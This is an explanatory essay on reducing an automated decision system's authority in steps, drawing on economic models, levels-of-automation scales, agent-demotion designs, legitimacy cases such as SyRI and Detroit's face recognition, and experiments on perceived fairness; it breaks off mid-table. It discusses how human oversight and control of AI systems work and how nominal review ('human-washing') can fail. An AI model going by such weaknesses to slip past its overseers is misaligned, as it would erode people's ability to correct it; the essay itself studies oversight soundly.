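# Reducing an AI system's decision authority in steps when it loses legitimacy

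## What does it mean to give an AI system authority over decisions?

An automated system has authority over a decision when its output settles a case. Public agencies use such systems to grant or refuse benefits, insurers use them to pay or reject claims, and a robotaxi decides when to pull out into traffic. The organisation that runs the system can take away some of this authority, all at once or in steps, if the system makes too many mistakes, breaks the law, or loses the acceptance of the people subject to it.

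Decision authority is the power to settle a case so that the outcome takes effect unless someone intervenes. For example, a city office might use software to process applications for a heating allowance. If the software reads each application, grants or refuses it, and sends out the letter, it has decision authority over those claims, even though an applicant can appeal and a manager can reverse a refusal. If it only gives each applicant a score and a clerk grants or refuses the claim, the software has no formal decision authority.

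### Capability and permission

An AI system may be able to decide a case well without having the authority to decide it, just as a junior lawyer may be able to settle a dispute but still need a partner's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a review procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil that rests on this distinction. Reviewers rate an AI system on two five-level scales. The first covers what the system can do, from recognising patterns on request to running a whole operation. The second covers what it may do, from single tasks at a person's command to acting freely within policies people wrote beforehand. Reviewers choose a permitted level that is no higher than the capability level and whose risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the application goes back for redesign.

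Two of the company's systems run one level below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It could plan and carry out repairs unsupervised, but a badly chosen repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on, so a supervisor approves the consequential actions. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It only advises, because engineers cannot correct a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

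A company can reduce an AI system's authority even if the system's capabilities haven't changed. Zheng and colleagues note that if operating conditions changed, the company could return the data-repair system to giving advice without rating its abilities again. They give no rule for which changes should trigger this.

### Formal and real authority

A person may sign a decision that someone else made. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its economic model, a subordinate investigates the options and proposes one to a principal, who holds the right to decide. The principal can always overrule the proposal, but she does so only if she has learned enough to identify a better option. Otherwise she approves it, because an alternative chosen blindly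 would probably be worse.

The clerk corresponds to the principal and the software to the subordinate. Let *p* be the chance that the clerk works out the right answer to a claim herself, and *q* the chance that the software has an answer to propose. The clerk really decides with chance *p*, and signs whatever the software proposed with chance (1 − *p*)*q*. If she has 150 claims and time to study 15 of them, *p* is about 0.1. If the software has an answer for every claim, *q* is 1, and the software has real authority over about nine claims in ten, even though every letter carries the clerk's name.

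How much this matters depends on how well the software's answers suit the office. In the model, the principal's expected gain is *pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*, minus the cost of her effort. *B* is the value of her preferred outcome, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's preferred outcome. When *α* is near 1, she loses little by signing off on the subordinate's choice. In a real office, though, a clerk who studies one claim in ten will also have trouble noticing when *α* has dropped.

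Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to the subordinate, and an office that has just taken decisions away from its software is likely to suffer from both. Their model doesn't fit the office exactly, because a human subordinate wants things of his own, such as a better career or less work, while software has whatever target its developers gave it. But the mechanism only requires that proposals sometimes differ from what the clerk would choose if she knew the case. So an office can return formal authority to people and change almost none of the outcomes.

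Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to compare how hard a person works when she has the final say and when an AI system has it. The organisation first assigns the final say, and the person then chooses how much effort to put into the case. Write *E* for the chance that the AI finds the organisation's best answer, *b* for what the person gains if her preferred answer goes through, and *β* for the fraction of *b* she gets from the AI's answer. She increases her effort until the burden of one more unit equals (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI has the final say, or (1 − *Eβ*)*b* if she has it. Since *β* is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she has the final say as when the AI does.

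For example, suppose that effort *e* is the chance that she finds the answer and reduces her payoff by *e*²/2, with *b* = 1 and *β* = 0.5. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, her effort is 0.6 when she decides and 0.2 when the AI does. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, her effort falls to 0.55 and 0.1, respectively. Athey and colleagues liken her reduced effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

The same formulas imply that adding an AI can leave the organisation worse off. If a person wants exactly what the organisation wants, and effort is as hard for her as before, she always finds the answer without an AI. If an AI that finds the answer half the time is given the final say, her effort also drops to a half, and together they find the answer in three cases out of four.

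This is theory, not an experiment. The model covers a single decision, leaves out the 150 claims on the desk, and assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable the AI is. The direction of the effects is probably safer to carry over to practice than their size. Getting the final say back gives people a reason to look harder at cases, but they put in less effort as the AI gets better, regardless of who has the final say.

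### From ten levels of automation to five steps

Engineers described levels of automation between none and full long before AI systems handled benefit claims. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of such levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed the scale into a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

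One scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a set of options, at level 3 a narrower set, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. At level 7 it always tells the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

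Researchers disagree about what such scales are good for. Jamieson and Skraaning, like Kaber, another human-factors researcher, doubt that models of this kind describe how operators behave in complex systems. The middle of a scale can also be a poor compromise. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. A scale describes who does what, but it is a poor predictor of how well the arrangement will work.

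Ten levels are also more than a comparison between a benefits office and a robotaxi can use. Five will do.

| Step | Arrangement | In the heating-allowance office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI alone | The software grants or refuses, and nobody looks unless the applicant appeals |
| 2 | AI decides, people audit a sample | The software sends the letters, and an auditor later rechecks one claim in fifty |
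| 3 | AI recommends, a person decides | The clerk sees the software's answer, then signs or changes it |
| 4 | A person decides first, the AI checks | The clerk records her answer before she sees the software's, and a mismatch sends the claim to a second clerk |
| 5 | Person alone | The clerk works without the software |

Steps 3 and 4 are forms of hybrid review, an arrangement in which an AI system and a person both contribute to the decision on a case. An auditor at step 2 usually arrives after the letter has gone out. Formal authority passes to the clerk between steps 2 and 3, but real authority may not follow until step 4, where she has to commit herself to an answer before the software's answer can sway her. (She can still guess, of course.)

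Policy documents more often use the terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches these terms to risk. People "on the loop" monitor low-risk systems and step in when something looks wrong, people "in the loop" correct the output of riskier systems as it appears, and people "in command" make the final decision in the most sensitive settings. These terms are useful for sorting systems by risk, but step 4 doesn't clearly fit any of them, because in each arrangement the person responds to something the AI has already produced.

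### Scope, stakes limit and fallback

An office can put different claims on different steps. Suppose the heating-allowance software may decide alone on claims of up to €600 a year from tenants with a regular wage. The wage condition defines the software's scope, which is the cases, places or conditions in which a system may act. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call this the operational design domain, and it covers things like roads, speeds and weather. The €600 is a stakes limit, the largest sum, penalty or possible harm that a system may decide on without a person.

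A waged tenant applies for €400, and the software pays. Her neighbour, also waged but with a large family, applies for €900, which is over the limit, so the software recommends an answer and the clerk decides. A self-employed applicant falls outside the software's scope, and the clerk handles that claim alone. Then the data feed from the tax office breaks, and the software can no longer check wages. The office needs a fallback, meaning the people, procedures or simpler systems that take over when an automated system fails or loses authority. Here it might be two clerks with a paper checklist, who process a tenth of the usual number of claims.

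A change reduces an AI system's authority if it gives people more say over some cases and doesn't give the system more say over any. If the office lowers the limit to €300 but lets the software start handling self-employed applicants, it has rearranged the software's authority without reducing it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a formal version of the same idea. One state of authority is a contraction of another only if it is stricter in some respect and more permissive in none, which implies that the old state allowed every request the new one allows. Shajari uses the term "lateral reconfiguration" for a change that narrows authority in one respect and widens it in another.

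### Between on and off

An on/off switch applies to all these claims at once. Suppose the software has started to miscalculate allowances for large families, who make up 4% of applicants. Switching it off sends the claims of the other 96% to the clerks too. Moving every claim to step 3 is hardly better, because the clerks then spread their attention over thousands of sound recommendations, and *p* falls for the claims that need a careful look. A manager who has only the switch, and knows how much disruption it causes, also has a reason to delay using it.

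Most controls on an AI system come in degrees. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an institution can restrict a system's tools more or less tightly, set a higher or lower threshold for requiring approval, and monitor the system more or less closely. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owners tested it under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. When a market disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent can go from live trading to smaller position limits, to human approval of its orders, or to recommendations only, even though the agent itself has not changed.

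Removing an AI system's authority over only some cases requires a way to tell those cases apart. DeBardeleben recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of the AI company Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everybody. That episode concerned access to a model rather than authority over cases, but an office that cannot pick out the faulty claims has the same problem, and it may well be right to switch off the system's authority entirely.

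### Earning authority and losing it

Much of the 2026 writing on AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions, treats autonomy as something a system earns. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) is typical. It sets out four stages from assistance to full autonomy, and calls for evidence of safety and explicit human approval before each increase. It also provides for suspending an agent and handing control to people when something looks abnormal, which is closer to shutting the agent off than to moving it down a stage. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) criticizes existing taxonomies for not specifying how systems move between levels. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar gap in the work it reviews, and sets out to measure how a policy for such moves behaves.

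That complaint is becoming outdated, though. Weber and Taneja's own system automatically demotes an agent, one skill at a time, when people have to correct its output too often, but a person must authorise every promotion. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), too, a controller program may lower a skill's level after a severe failure, but only a person may raise it. The paper leaves open how outcomes should otherwise change the level. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a network-repair agent loses autonomy for a single category of incident once failures in that category pass a threshold. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatic demotion for coding agents, and under *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) an agent keeps its access rights only while it meets the required measures of trust. Shajari goes further than most and treats authority as reversible from the start.

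Designs for withdrawing authority exist, but the evidence for them is thin. Shajari tested contraction and recovery in one domain, against a simulated broker. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per arm and measured whether changing technique restored output quality, so it did not test demotion. Their rule also depends on reviewers checking the work. They acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. The clerk who studies one claim in ten, for example, would produce a very low correction rate.

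The triggers in these designs are also mostly measures of performance, such as failure rates and corrections. A benefits system can do well on all of them and still lose its legitimacy, or standing to decide, if a court finds that it has no legal basis or claimants refuse to accept a machine's decision about their heating benefits.

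## When has an automated system lost its legitimacy, and does human involvement restore it?

An automated system can be legitimate in three senses, and it can lose legitimacy in one sense while keeping it in the others. It is lawful if the law permits the way the organisation uses it. It is morally justified if there are good enough reasons to let it decide, given how its decisions affect people. It is accepted if those people treat its decisions as binding without being forced to. A court can settle whether the system is lawful, and a survey can measure whether it is accepted. Whether it is morally justified has to be argued, and people will probably keep disagreeing about it.

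The usual remedy for a problem with any of the three is to put a person back into the decision. This seems to work much better for acceptance than for the other two.

### Unlawful, rejected or wrong

On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled on SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), an instrument that the Dutch government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state interfere with private life only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. In a passage that the blogger Bouter (2020) quotes, the court found no "fair balance" between the law's social purpose and its intrusion into private life. It also called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

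Those grounds don't depend on how often SyRI was wrong. Greater accuracy would not have made the legislation more transparent, though it would have helped SyRI serve its purpose, which a court weighs against the intrusion. Having an official check every result would not have prevented the intrusion, because it came from analysing citizens' data on a large scale before any official reviewed the results.

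It is hard to say when SyRI lost its legitimacy. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using it in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The judgment followed in 2020 and became final because the government did not appeal. But if the legislation violated the Convention, it had done so from the start. An organisation that waits for a judgment before it restricts a system will usually be responding to a fault that has existed for a long time.

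An automated system can also lose public acceptance while it still has legal authority. In 2020, public anger led governments to drop the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades, although no court had struck it down.

The reverse case gets less attention because nobody complains. Suppose a fault in the heating-allowance software gives every large family €200 too much. The families are content and don't appeal, but the office is spending money it has no right to spend. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) reports a Radboud University study that makes their reaction plausible. Researchers gave more than 1,000 people scenarios about online dating and shares, and the participants readily accepted an algorithm's decisions as long as they expected to get something they wanted.

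Evidence that a system works does not settle whether its use is morally justified. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* discusses PredPol, software that marks likely crime spots on a city map so that police can concentrate on them. There is evidence that it helps against property crime. That is a reason to use it, but a resident of a marked area can accept the evidence and still ask what entitles the police to watch her street more closely than others.

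### What a person on each case can and cannot repair

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three stages. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens' wishes shape a decision, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is proper and open to checks, and output legitimacy on whether the results are good. In *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur*, Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens (2021) use this division to sort the ways algorithms can undermine a government's legitimacy, and find two threats at each stage. They note that legitimacy at one stage does not guarantee it at another, since a very effective algorithm may still fail basic standards of proper administration.

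The remedies also differ. The table lists their six threats and adds what a clerk could do about each if she decided every heating-allowance claim herself.

| Threat | Stage | What the clerk could do |
|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives lose control over rules that developers write into the software | Input | Nothing, if she applies the same rules |
| Citizens have no part in designing the system | Input | Nothing |
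| The process breaches privacy or other legal standards | Throughput | Handle unusual cases properly, but not undo the data collection |
| Nobody can check the decision or answer for it | Throughput | Answer for it, if she can see how the software reached its result |
| The system costs a lot and achieves little | Output | Nothing, and her salary adds to the cost |
| The results are biased, or people never reach a human being | Output | Talk to applicants, and correct the bias she notices |

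Meijer and colleagues describe a police project in the Dutch city of Roermond that shows how little human involvement may help. Sensors and an algorithm flagged vehicles as high-risk, partly by country of origin, and the police could then stop them. Amnesty International objected that the system mainly discriminated against people from Eastern Europe. Officers could let a flagged car go, but that did not make the police check the cars the algorithm hadn't flagged.

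Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) conclude in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* that no single measure is enough, and call for a mix, from legal structures and civic participation to closer monitoring. An office that is about to reduce a system's authority needs to know what has gone wrong before it chooses a step. Moving from step 1 to step 3 can help with an unusual claim that needs individual judgment, but it does very little about a database that the office should never have built.

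### Should a system with a better record keep its authority?

Some people think it is wrong to take authority away from an accurate system. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* presents the argument that human judges are prone to bias and nobody can see into their minds, so courts should replace them with something more accurate and consistent. It then raises concerns about procedural fairness. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who asks only that AI judges be at least as fair as human ones. Defenders of robotaxis make a similar argument from Waymo's safety record.

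Applied to the heating-allowance office, the argument has four premises:

1. The software and the clerks both make mistakes, and their mistakes harm people.
2. On the claims in question, the software's mistakes do less harm than the clerks' mistakes would.
3. If two ways of deciding differ only in how much harm their mistakes do, the office ought to use the less harmful one.
4. The two ways do not differ in any other respect that outweighs this.

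It follows that the office ought to leave the decisions to the software.

The third premise is hard to deny. The second is a factual claim, and it is easy to test with the wrong comparison. The software should be compared with the overloaded clerks who would actually take over, and that comparison favours the software. But the record has to describe the software as it is today. If the tax office changed its data feed in March, a good record up to February is little evidence of how well the software works in April.

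One objection to the second premise is that a low average error rate can hide a high error rate for a particular group. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a year, and clerks get 5% of them wrong, whoever applies. The software gets 2% wrong for most applicants but 20% wrong for the 400 large families.

| Who decides | Errors, large families (400) | Errors, everyone else (9,600) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
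| Clerks | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Software | 80 | 192 | 272 |
| Clerks for large families, software for the rest | 20 | 192 | 212 |

The software nearly halves total errors but quadruples them for large families. Those families seem to have a fair complaint, even if other people's claims are going well. But a defender of the software has a good reply. The last row shows that returning only large families' claims to clerks produces fewer errors than giving all claims to either the clerks or the software, and returning every claim would cause 228 more wrong decisions than leaving the software alone. The objection therefore supports reducing the software's authority over large families' claims, but not over all claims.

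The reply works only if the office knows which group is suffering. It can find this out for a group of 400 families, but not reliably for 12 applicants in some rarer situation. Two errors among those 12 might indicate a serious fault or might be chance, since the clerks' ordinary error rate would produce two or more about 12% of the time. The office then has to decide what to do without good statistics, and a better average doesn't help it decide.

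The second objection is to the fourth premise. An office that refuses someone's heating allowance owes her reasons, and "our software is right 97% of the time" is not a reason that concerns her claim. Chen and colleagues trace a strong form of this view to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that adjudication gives the affected person a special way to take part in the decision, by presenting proofs and arguments for her side. They add that if a machine cannot respond to reasons, automated adjudication is an oxymoron.

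That condition is less certain now that language models can read an objection and reply to it. The reply may not report what actually drove the decision, but a clerk's written reasons may not either. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much reasons matter to the public. They showed 4,250 Germans official decisions on an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's course. Participants learned that either officials or an automated system had decided. Some got no reasons, some read only that the decision followed "applicable regulations", and some read the general criteria. Others also read how the criteria applied to the case, or what would have had to be different for another outcome.

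Reasons tied to the individual case raised fairness ratings for both human and automated decisions. The increase was larger for automated ones, which narrowed the gap and in some cases effectively closed it. This suggests that much of what people miss in an automated decision is an explanation rather than a human being. The result doesn't show that the software met its duty to give reasons, because Henning and Langenbach wrote stylised explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working system, and because an applicant may be satisfied with a false reason.

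The third objection is that someone must answer for errors. Meijer and colleagues describe how responsibility can disappear when each person involved can blame another. The official who uses an algorithm cannot fully understand it, the developer did not write the rules it later learned, and other people manage the data.

This is a serious problem, but requiring a clerk to sign every letter is a poor solution, because a clerk who signs most of her claims unread can be blamed for errors she had no real chance to prevent. The office could instead name a senior official who answers for the software, pay compensation for its mistakes, and let any applicant have a person reconsider the result. Meijer and colleagues want the law to guarantee this reconsideration by a person. With all these measures in place, the software could still make the first decision alone.

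The better-record argument therefore still applies to how far a system's authority should be cut. It gives an office a good reason to leave authority in place where the software does well for everyone the office can check, provided that people get reasons for decisions and have someone to turn to. It does not defend a system like SyRI, whose fault was of a different kind.

### How much human involvement people want

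In most experiments on acceptance, researchers describe a decision, vary who makes it, and ask people how fair or legitimate it seems.

In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read one of three accounts of how the European Union might divide its annual budget. In the first, politicians decided, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, the system suggested a budget and politicians passed it. Participants rated the process on five-point scales, and the table shows how ratings for the second and third accounts differed from those for the first.

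| What people rated | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of reaching the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Agreement with the decision | −0.35 | No significant difference |

The researchers had expected people to rate AI as better at reaching the goals, but people rated it worse. Involving politicians was enough to restore three of the four ratings. The exception was the rating for citizens' say, which fell even though elected politicians still had the last word. That rating was already low, at 1.9 out of 5, when politicians decided alone. The panel was not representative of Germany, and dividing a continent's budget is very different from deciding one household's allowance.

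Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo ran an online experiment on assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop", and judged this assurance important for public trust in AI.

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who loses a dispute over a damaged camera, is denied bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was made. Participants were told that the decision-maker, human or algorithm, was highly competent. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The researchers had thought people might mind an algorithm less in the camera dispute than in sentencing, but they found no significant difference.

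A repeat of the experiment in March 2021 used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. The human judge scored 0.58 points higher than the algorithm. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 and an understandable decision by 0.30, and neither effect clearly differed between the human and the algorithm. Together they offset the gap, so an algorithm that gives John a hearing and a decision he can understand scores about as well as a human judge who gives him neither. A human judge who gives him both still scores higher. Who decided and whether there was a hearing explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

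In an exploratory analysis of why people rated the algorithm lower, Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more of the gap than the feeling that a machine could not understand John or give him a voice. If that is right, a public failure should substantially reduce acceptance of an automated system, because it damages the beliefs on which acceptance rests.

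Unlike these two experiments, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) included a human who reviews the algorithm's answer. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Adding the human reviewer removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions. In a seminar on the same work, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Hermstrüwer (2026) explains that some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, and that the brief review was enough to remove the gap.

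*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 264 participants, who rated AI judges as less fair and rated a human and AI together much like a human alone. But in an earlier experiment with American crowdworkers, an algorithm with a closely involved human scored higher than a human alone. An algorithm with a barely involved human scored the same as a human alone, and the algorithm by itself again scored lowest.

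The basic finding has held up fairly well, but it is not universal. In the 2026 experiments, the human reviewer fully closed the gap among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Henning and Langenbach point to studies in which people preferred automated decisions, for example in traffic control and university admissions. In an experiment using a game with a common fund and punishments for rule-breaking, serious offenders preferred an algorithm to a human punisher when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. People who expect to be punished may see a human's discretion as a risk.

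The result about brief review is the most troubling for anyone planning to reduce a system's authority. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act rest on the hope that people will catch the system's errors, which will lower the risk and so build trust. In the 2026 experiments, people trusted the system even though review had neither caught errors nor lowered the risk. The researchers call this danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Public approval clearly doesn't show whether real reviewers catch many errors.

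### After a failure

Almost all of these participants judged imaginary systems that had not failed. The public is in a different position when a benefits office has just admitted to wrongly refusing hundreds of claims, and there is much less research on that situation.

In one experiment, people saw identical predictions that they believed came from either an analyst or a model. They considered the model's predictions less fair and harder to interpret, and this gap tended to widen when the predictions contained biased errors. A system that has treated one group badly may therefore need more than the usual repair. But the experiment did not test whether adding a person afterwards would have helped.

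In a study of trust repair, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials did worst. This suggests that an organisation should not expect an apology to restore much trust if the system keeps making errors.

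The robot study is a weak basis for predictions about public agencies. The robot's partner watched the mistakes happen and could see whether the next attempt went better. A heating-allowance applicant gets one letter a year, so she can't tell whether the software has improved, and unlike someone who has lost patience with a robot, she can't go elsewhere. The robot also kept its role throughout, with words as the only remedy, whereas an agency can take decisions away from its software.

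A more useful experiment would tell all participants about the same failure and then vary the organisation's response: leave the system unchanged, apologise, add a brief human review, add a thorough one, or hand the affected cases entirely to people. None of the experiments above does this, so it is uncertain whether human involvement restores acceptance after a scandal as easily as it creates acceptance for an imaginary court. If it does, complaints to the heating-allowance office will fall once a clerk's name appears on the letters, even if she has read hardly any of the files. The office would then have to recheck a sample of claims to learn whether the large families are getting the right amount.

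## Which parts of a system's authority can be cut while it keeps running?

An office that knows its software miscalculates allowances for large families can give those families' claims to clerks and leave the rest with the software. It can also lower the maximum sum the software can decide on, limit how many claims it handles in a day, disconnect one of its tools, or let it approve claims but not refuse them. These cuts guard against different mistakes, and some take far more staff time than others.

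### Authority as a rule

An office can write down its software's authority as a rule that gives every kind of case a place on the five-step scale, from 1 (AI alone) to 5 (person alone). Let *A*(*t*, *s*) be the step for a case of type *t* with stakes *s*. A new rule *A′* reduces the software's authority if

*A′*(*t*, *s*) ≥ *A*(*t*, *s*) for every combination of *t* and *s*,

and *A′*(*t*, *s*) is greater than *A*(*t*, *s*) for at least one combination. Some cases move toward the human end of the scale, and none move the other way.

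The second half of that condition is strict because even a few applicants newly assigned to the software may reasonably ask why a system in trouble has started deciding their claims.

Suppose a city pays one-off housing grants and receives 10,000 claims a year. Of these, 60% are for €1,000 or less, 30% are for between €1,000 and €5,000, and 10% are for more. One applicant in five at each level is self-employed. At first, software decides all claims up to €5,000 on its own, and clerks decide the rest after seeing its recommendation. The software refuses a quarter of the claims it decides. Then complaints come in, and the office reduces the software's authority in steps.

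| Rule | Claims the software settles alone | Claims that reach a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides all claims up to €5,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Limit falls to €1,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Claims from the self-employed also go to clerks | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| Software may approve but not refuse | 3,600 | 6,400 |

Claims over the new limit go to step 3, where a clerk sees the software's recommendation and makes the decision. Claims from the self-employed go to step 5, because the office no longer trusts the software to read their accounts.

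Each row reduces authority compared with the row above it. But if the office had to choose between lowering the limit and removing the self-employed, it couldn't use the definition to decide which cut goes further, because each leaves the software some claims that the other takes away. Lowering the limit takes away more claims, but the software would still decide an €800 claim from a self-employed applicant.

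The last cut adds a variable to the rule, because whether a claim stays with the software now depends on the outcome the software proposes. The rule becomes *A*(*t*, *s*, *o*), where *o* is that outcome. An €800 claim from a waged applicant is at step 1 if the software proposes granting it and at step 3 if it proposes refusing it.

### Human involvement and stakes limits

Moving claims along the scale leaves the software as it is and adds work for people. At step 2, an auditor who rechecks one claim in fifty reads 180 of the original 9,000 in a year. At step 4, a clerk works through every claim herself and a second clerk looks at each mismatch, so the office spends more time than it would with no software at all. In return it gets a second opinion, which is worth the extra time only if the software and the clerk tend to make different mistakes. Step 3 takes less time than step 4 because the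 clerk starts from the software's answer, but that also makes her more likely to repeat its errors.

A stakes limit is easier to announce and check. It caps the loss from any single mistake, whatever the cause, so the office doesn't have to understand the fault first. But it also sends clerks many claims the software would have decided correctly.

Money is a rough measure of harm, though. If €300 is wrongly refused, one applicant may lose her flat while another only misses a weekend away. The limit also has to apply to the sum claimed. If the software wrongly cuts a €4,000 claim to €900 and the office applies its €1,000 limit to the award, the mistake itself keeps the claim from reaching a clerk. An applicant who knows the limit can also split one large claim into several small ones, unless the office adds up everything a household has claimed that year.

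### Detroit removes types of case

Taking a type of case away from a system works well if the fault occurs only in cases of that type, but in Detroit the fault also occurred in other types of cases.

Detroit's police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. The software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with photographs in police databases and ranks the most similar faces. In September 2019, the city's police commissioners voted 8–3 to limit its use (Cwiek, 2019, *Detroit police commissioners approve facial recognition policy*). The resulting directive, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), allowed searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and the most serious kind of home invasion. It also banned searches on live or recorded video. A match counted only as a lead, and two trained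 examiners and a supervisor had to sign off on it.

The software had already misidentified two men, Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, and police had arrested them both. According to BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD’s facial recognition policy*, city officials maintained that neither arrest would have happened under the new policy. That is plausible for Williams, because his case concerned a theft from a shop, and such thefts were not on the list.

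In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after facial recognition software identified her as a suspect. The 2019 policy still allowed the software to be used in robbery cases. It had excluded the type of case in which the fault was first noticed, but that type of case was not the cause of the fault.

The ACLU, whose lawyers represented Williams, describes what police did with a match in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). The software picked out someone who resembled the suspect, police put that person's photograph in a lineup, and a witness identified the person. Because the software had chosen a lookalike, the witness was likely to choose the same face even if it belonged to an innocent person. In Williams's case the witness was a shop employee who had not been there during the theft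 and had only watched the surveillance video, so the lineup tested almost nothing that the software hadn't already tested.

In Detroit, every match was formally only a lead, so the software had never decided anything. Its real authority came from the lineup, which made a resemblance look like independent evidence. Extra examiners could do little about this because they were also comparing faces.

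Later cuts rightly limited what police could do with a match. In August 2023, Police Chief James White banned face recognition images from photo lineups and required two captains to review arrest warrants in cases that used the technology (Insurance Journal, 2023). In June 2024 the city settled with Williams, and *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) put the payment at $300,000. The settlement bars police from holding a lineup based on a match alone. A match and a lineup identification together are no longer enough for an arrest, so investigators need independent evidence such as phone data or DNA.

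Police must also tell prosecutors about weaknesses in the search, including how many other photographs of the same person were in the database. The ACLU notes that defence lawyers may then be able to get this information and use it to help clear their clients.

The settlement also covers past and future cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the agreement, which required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023. Police had to notify the prosecutor of any that lacked independent evidence. The city may not weaken the new protections for four years, and the court can enforce them.

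The Detroit Police Department ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The department ran 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists one lead from those nine searches and no policy violations. The settlement did not cap searches, but the extra work and narrower use of a match seem to have reduced them much as a cap would.

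Police attribute the decline to the stricter rules. They are probably right, although searches were already falling before the settlement, and the three lawsuits may also have made detectives more careful. It is harder to tell whether the cuts prevented wrongful arrests or let offenders escape. BridgeDetroit reported in 2026 that the department had no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. Police had finished the audit of old cases but could not immediately summarize its findings.

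### Volume, hours and tools

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of partial cuts for AI developers. It covers what a company could do if it discovered a catastrophic risk after releasing one of the most capable models. The paper's categories concern access to a model, so they correspond only loosely to authority over cases, but most have a counterpart in the housing-grant office.

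| Category | Example for an AI model | Counterpart for housing grants |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain customers, or serve only approved ones | Take the self-employed away from the software |
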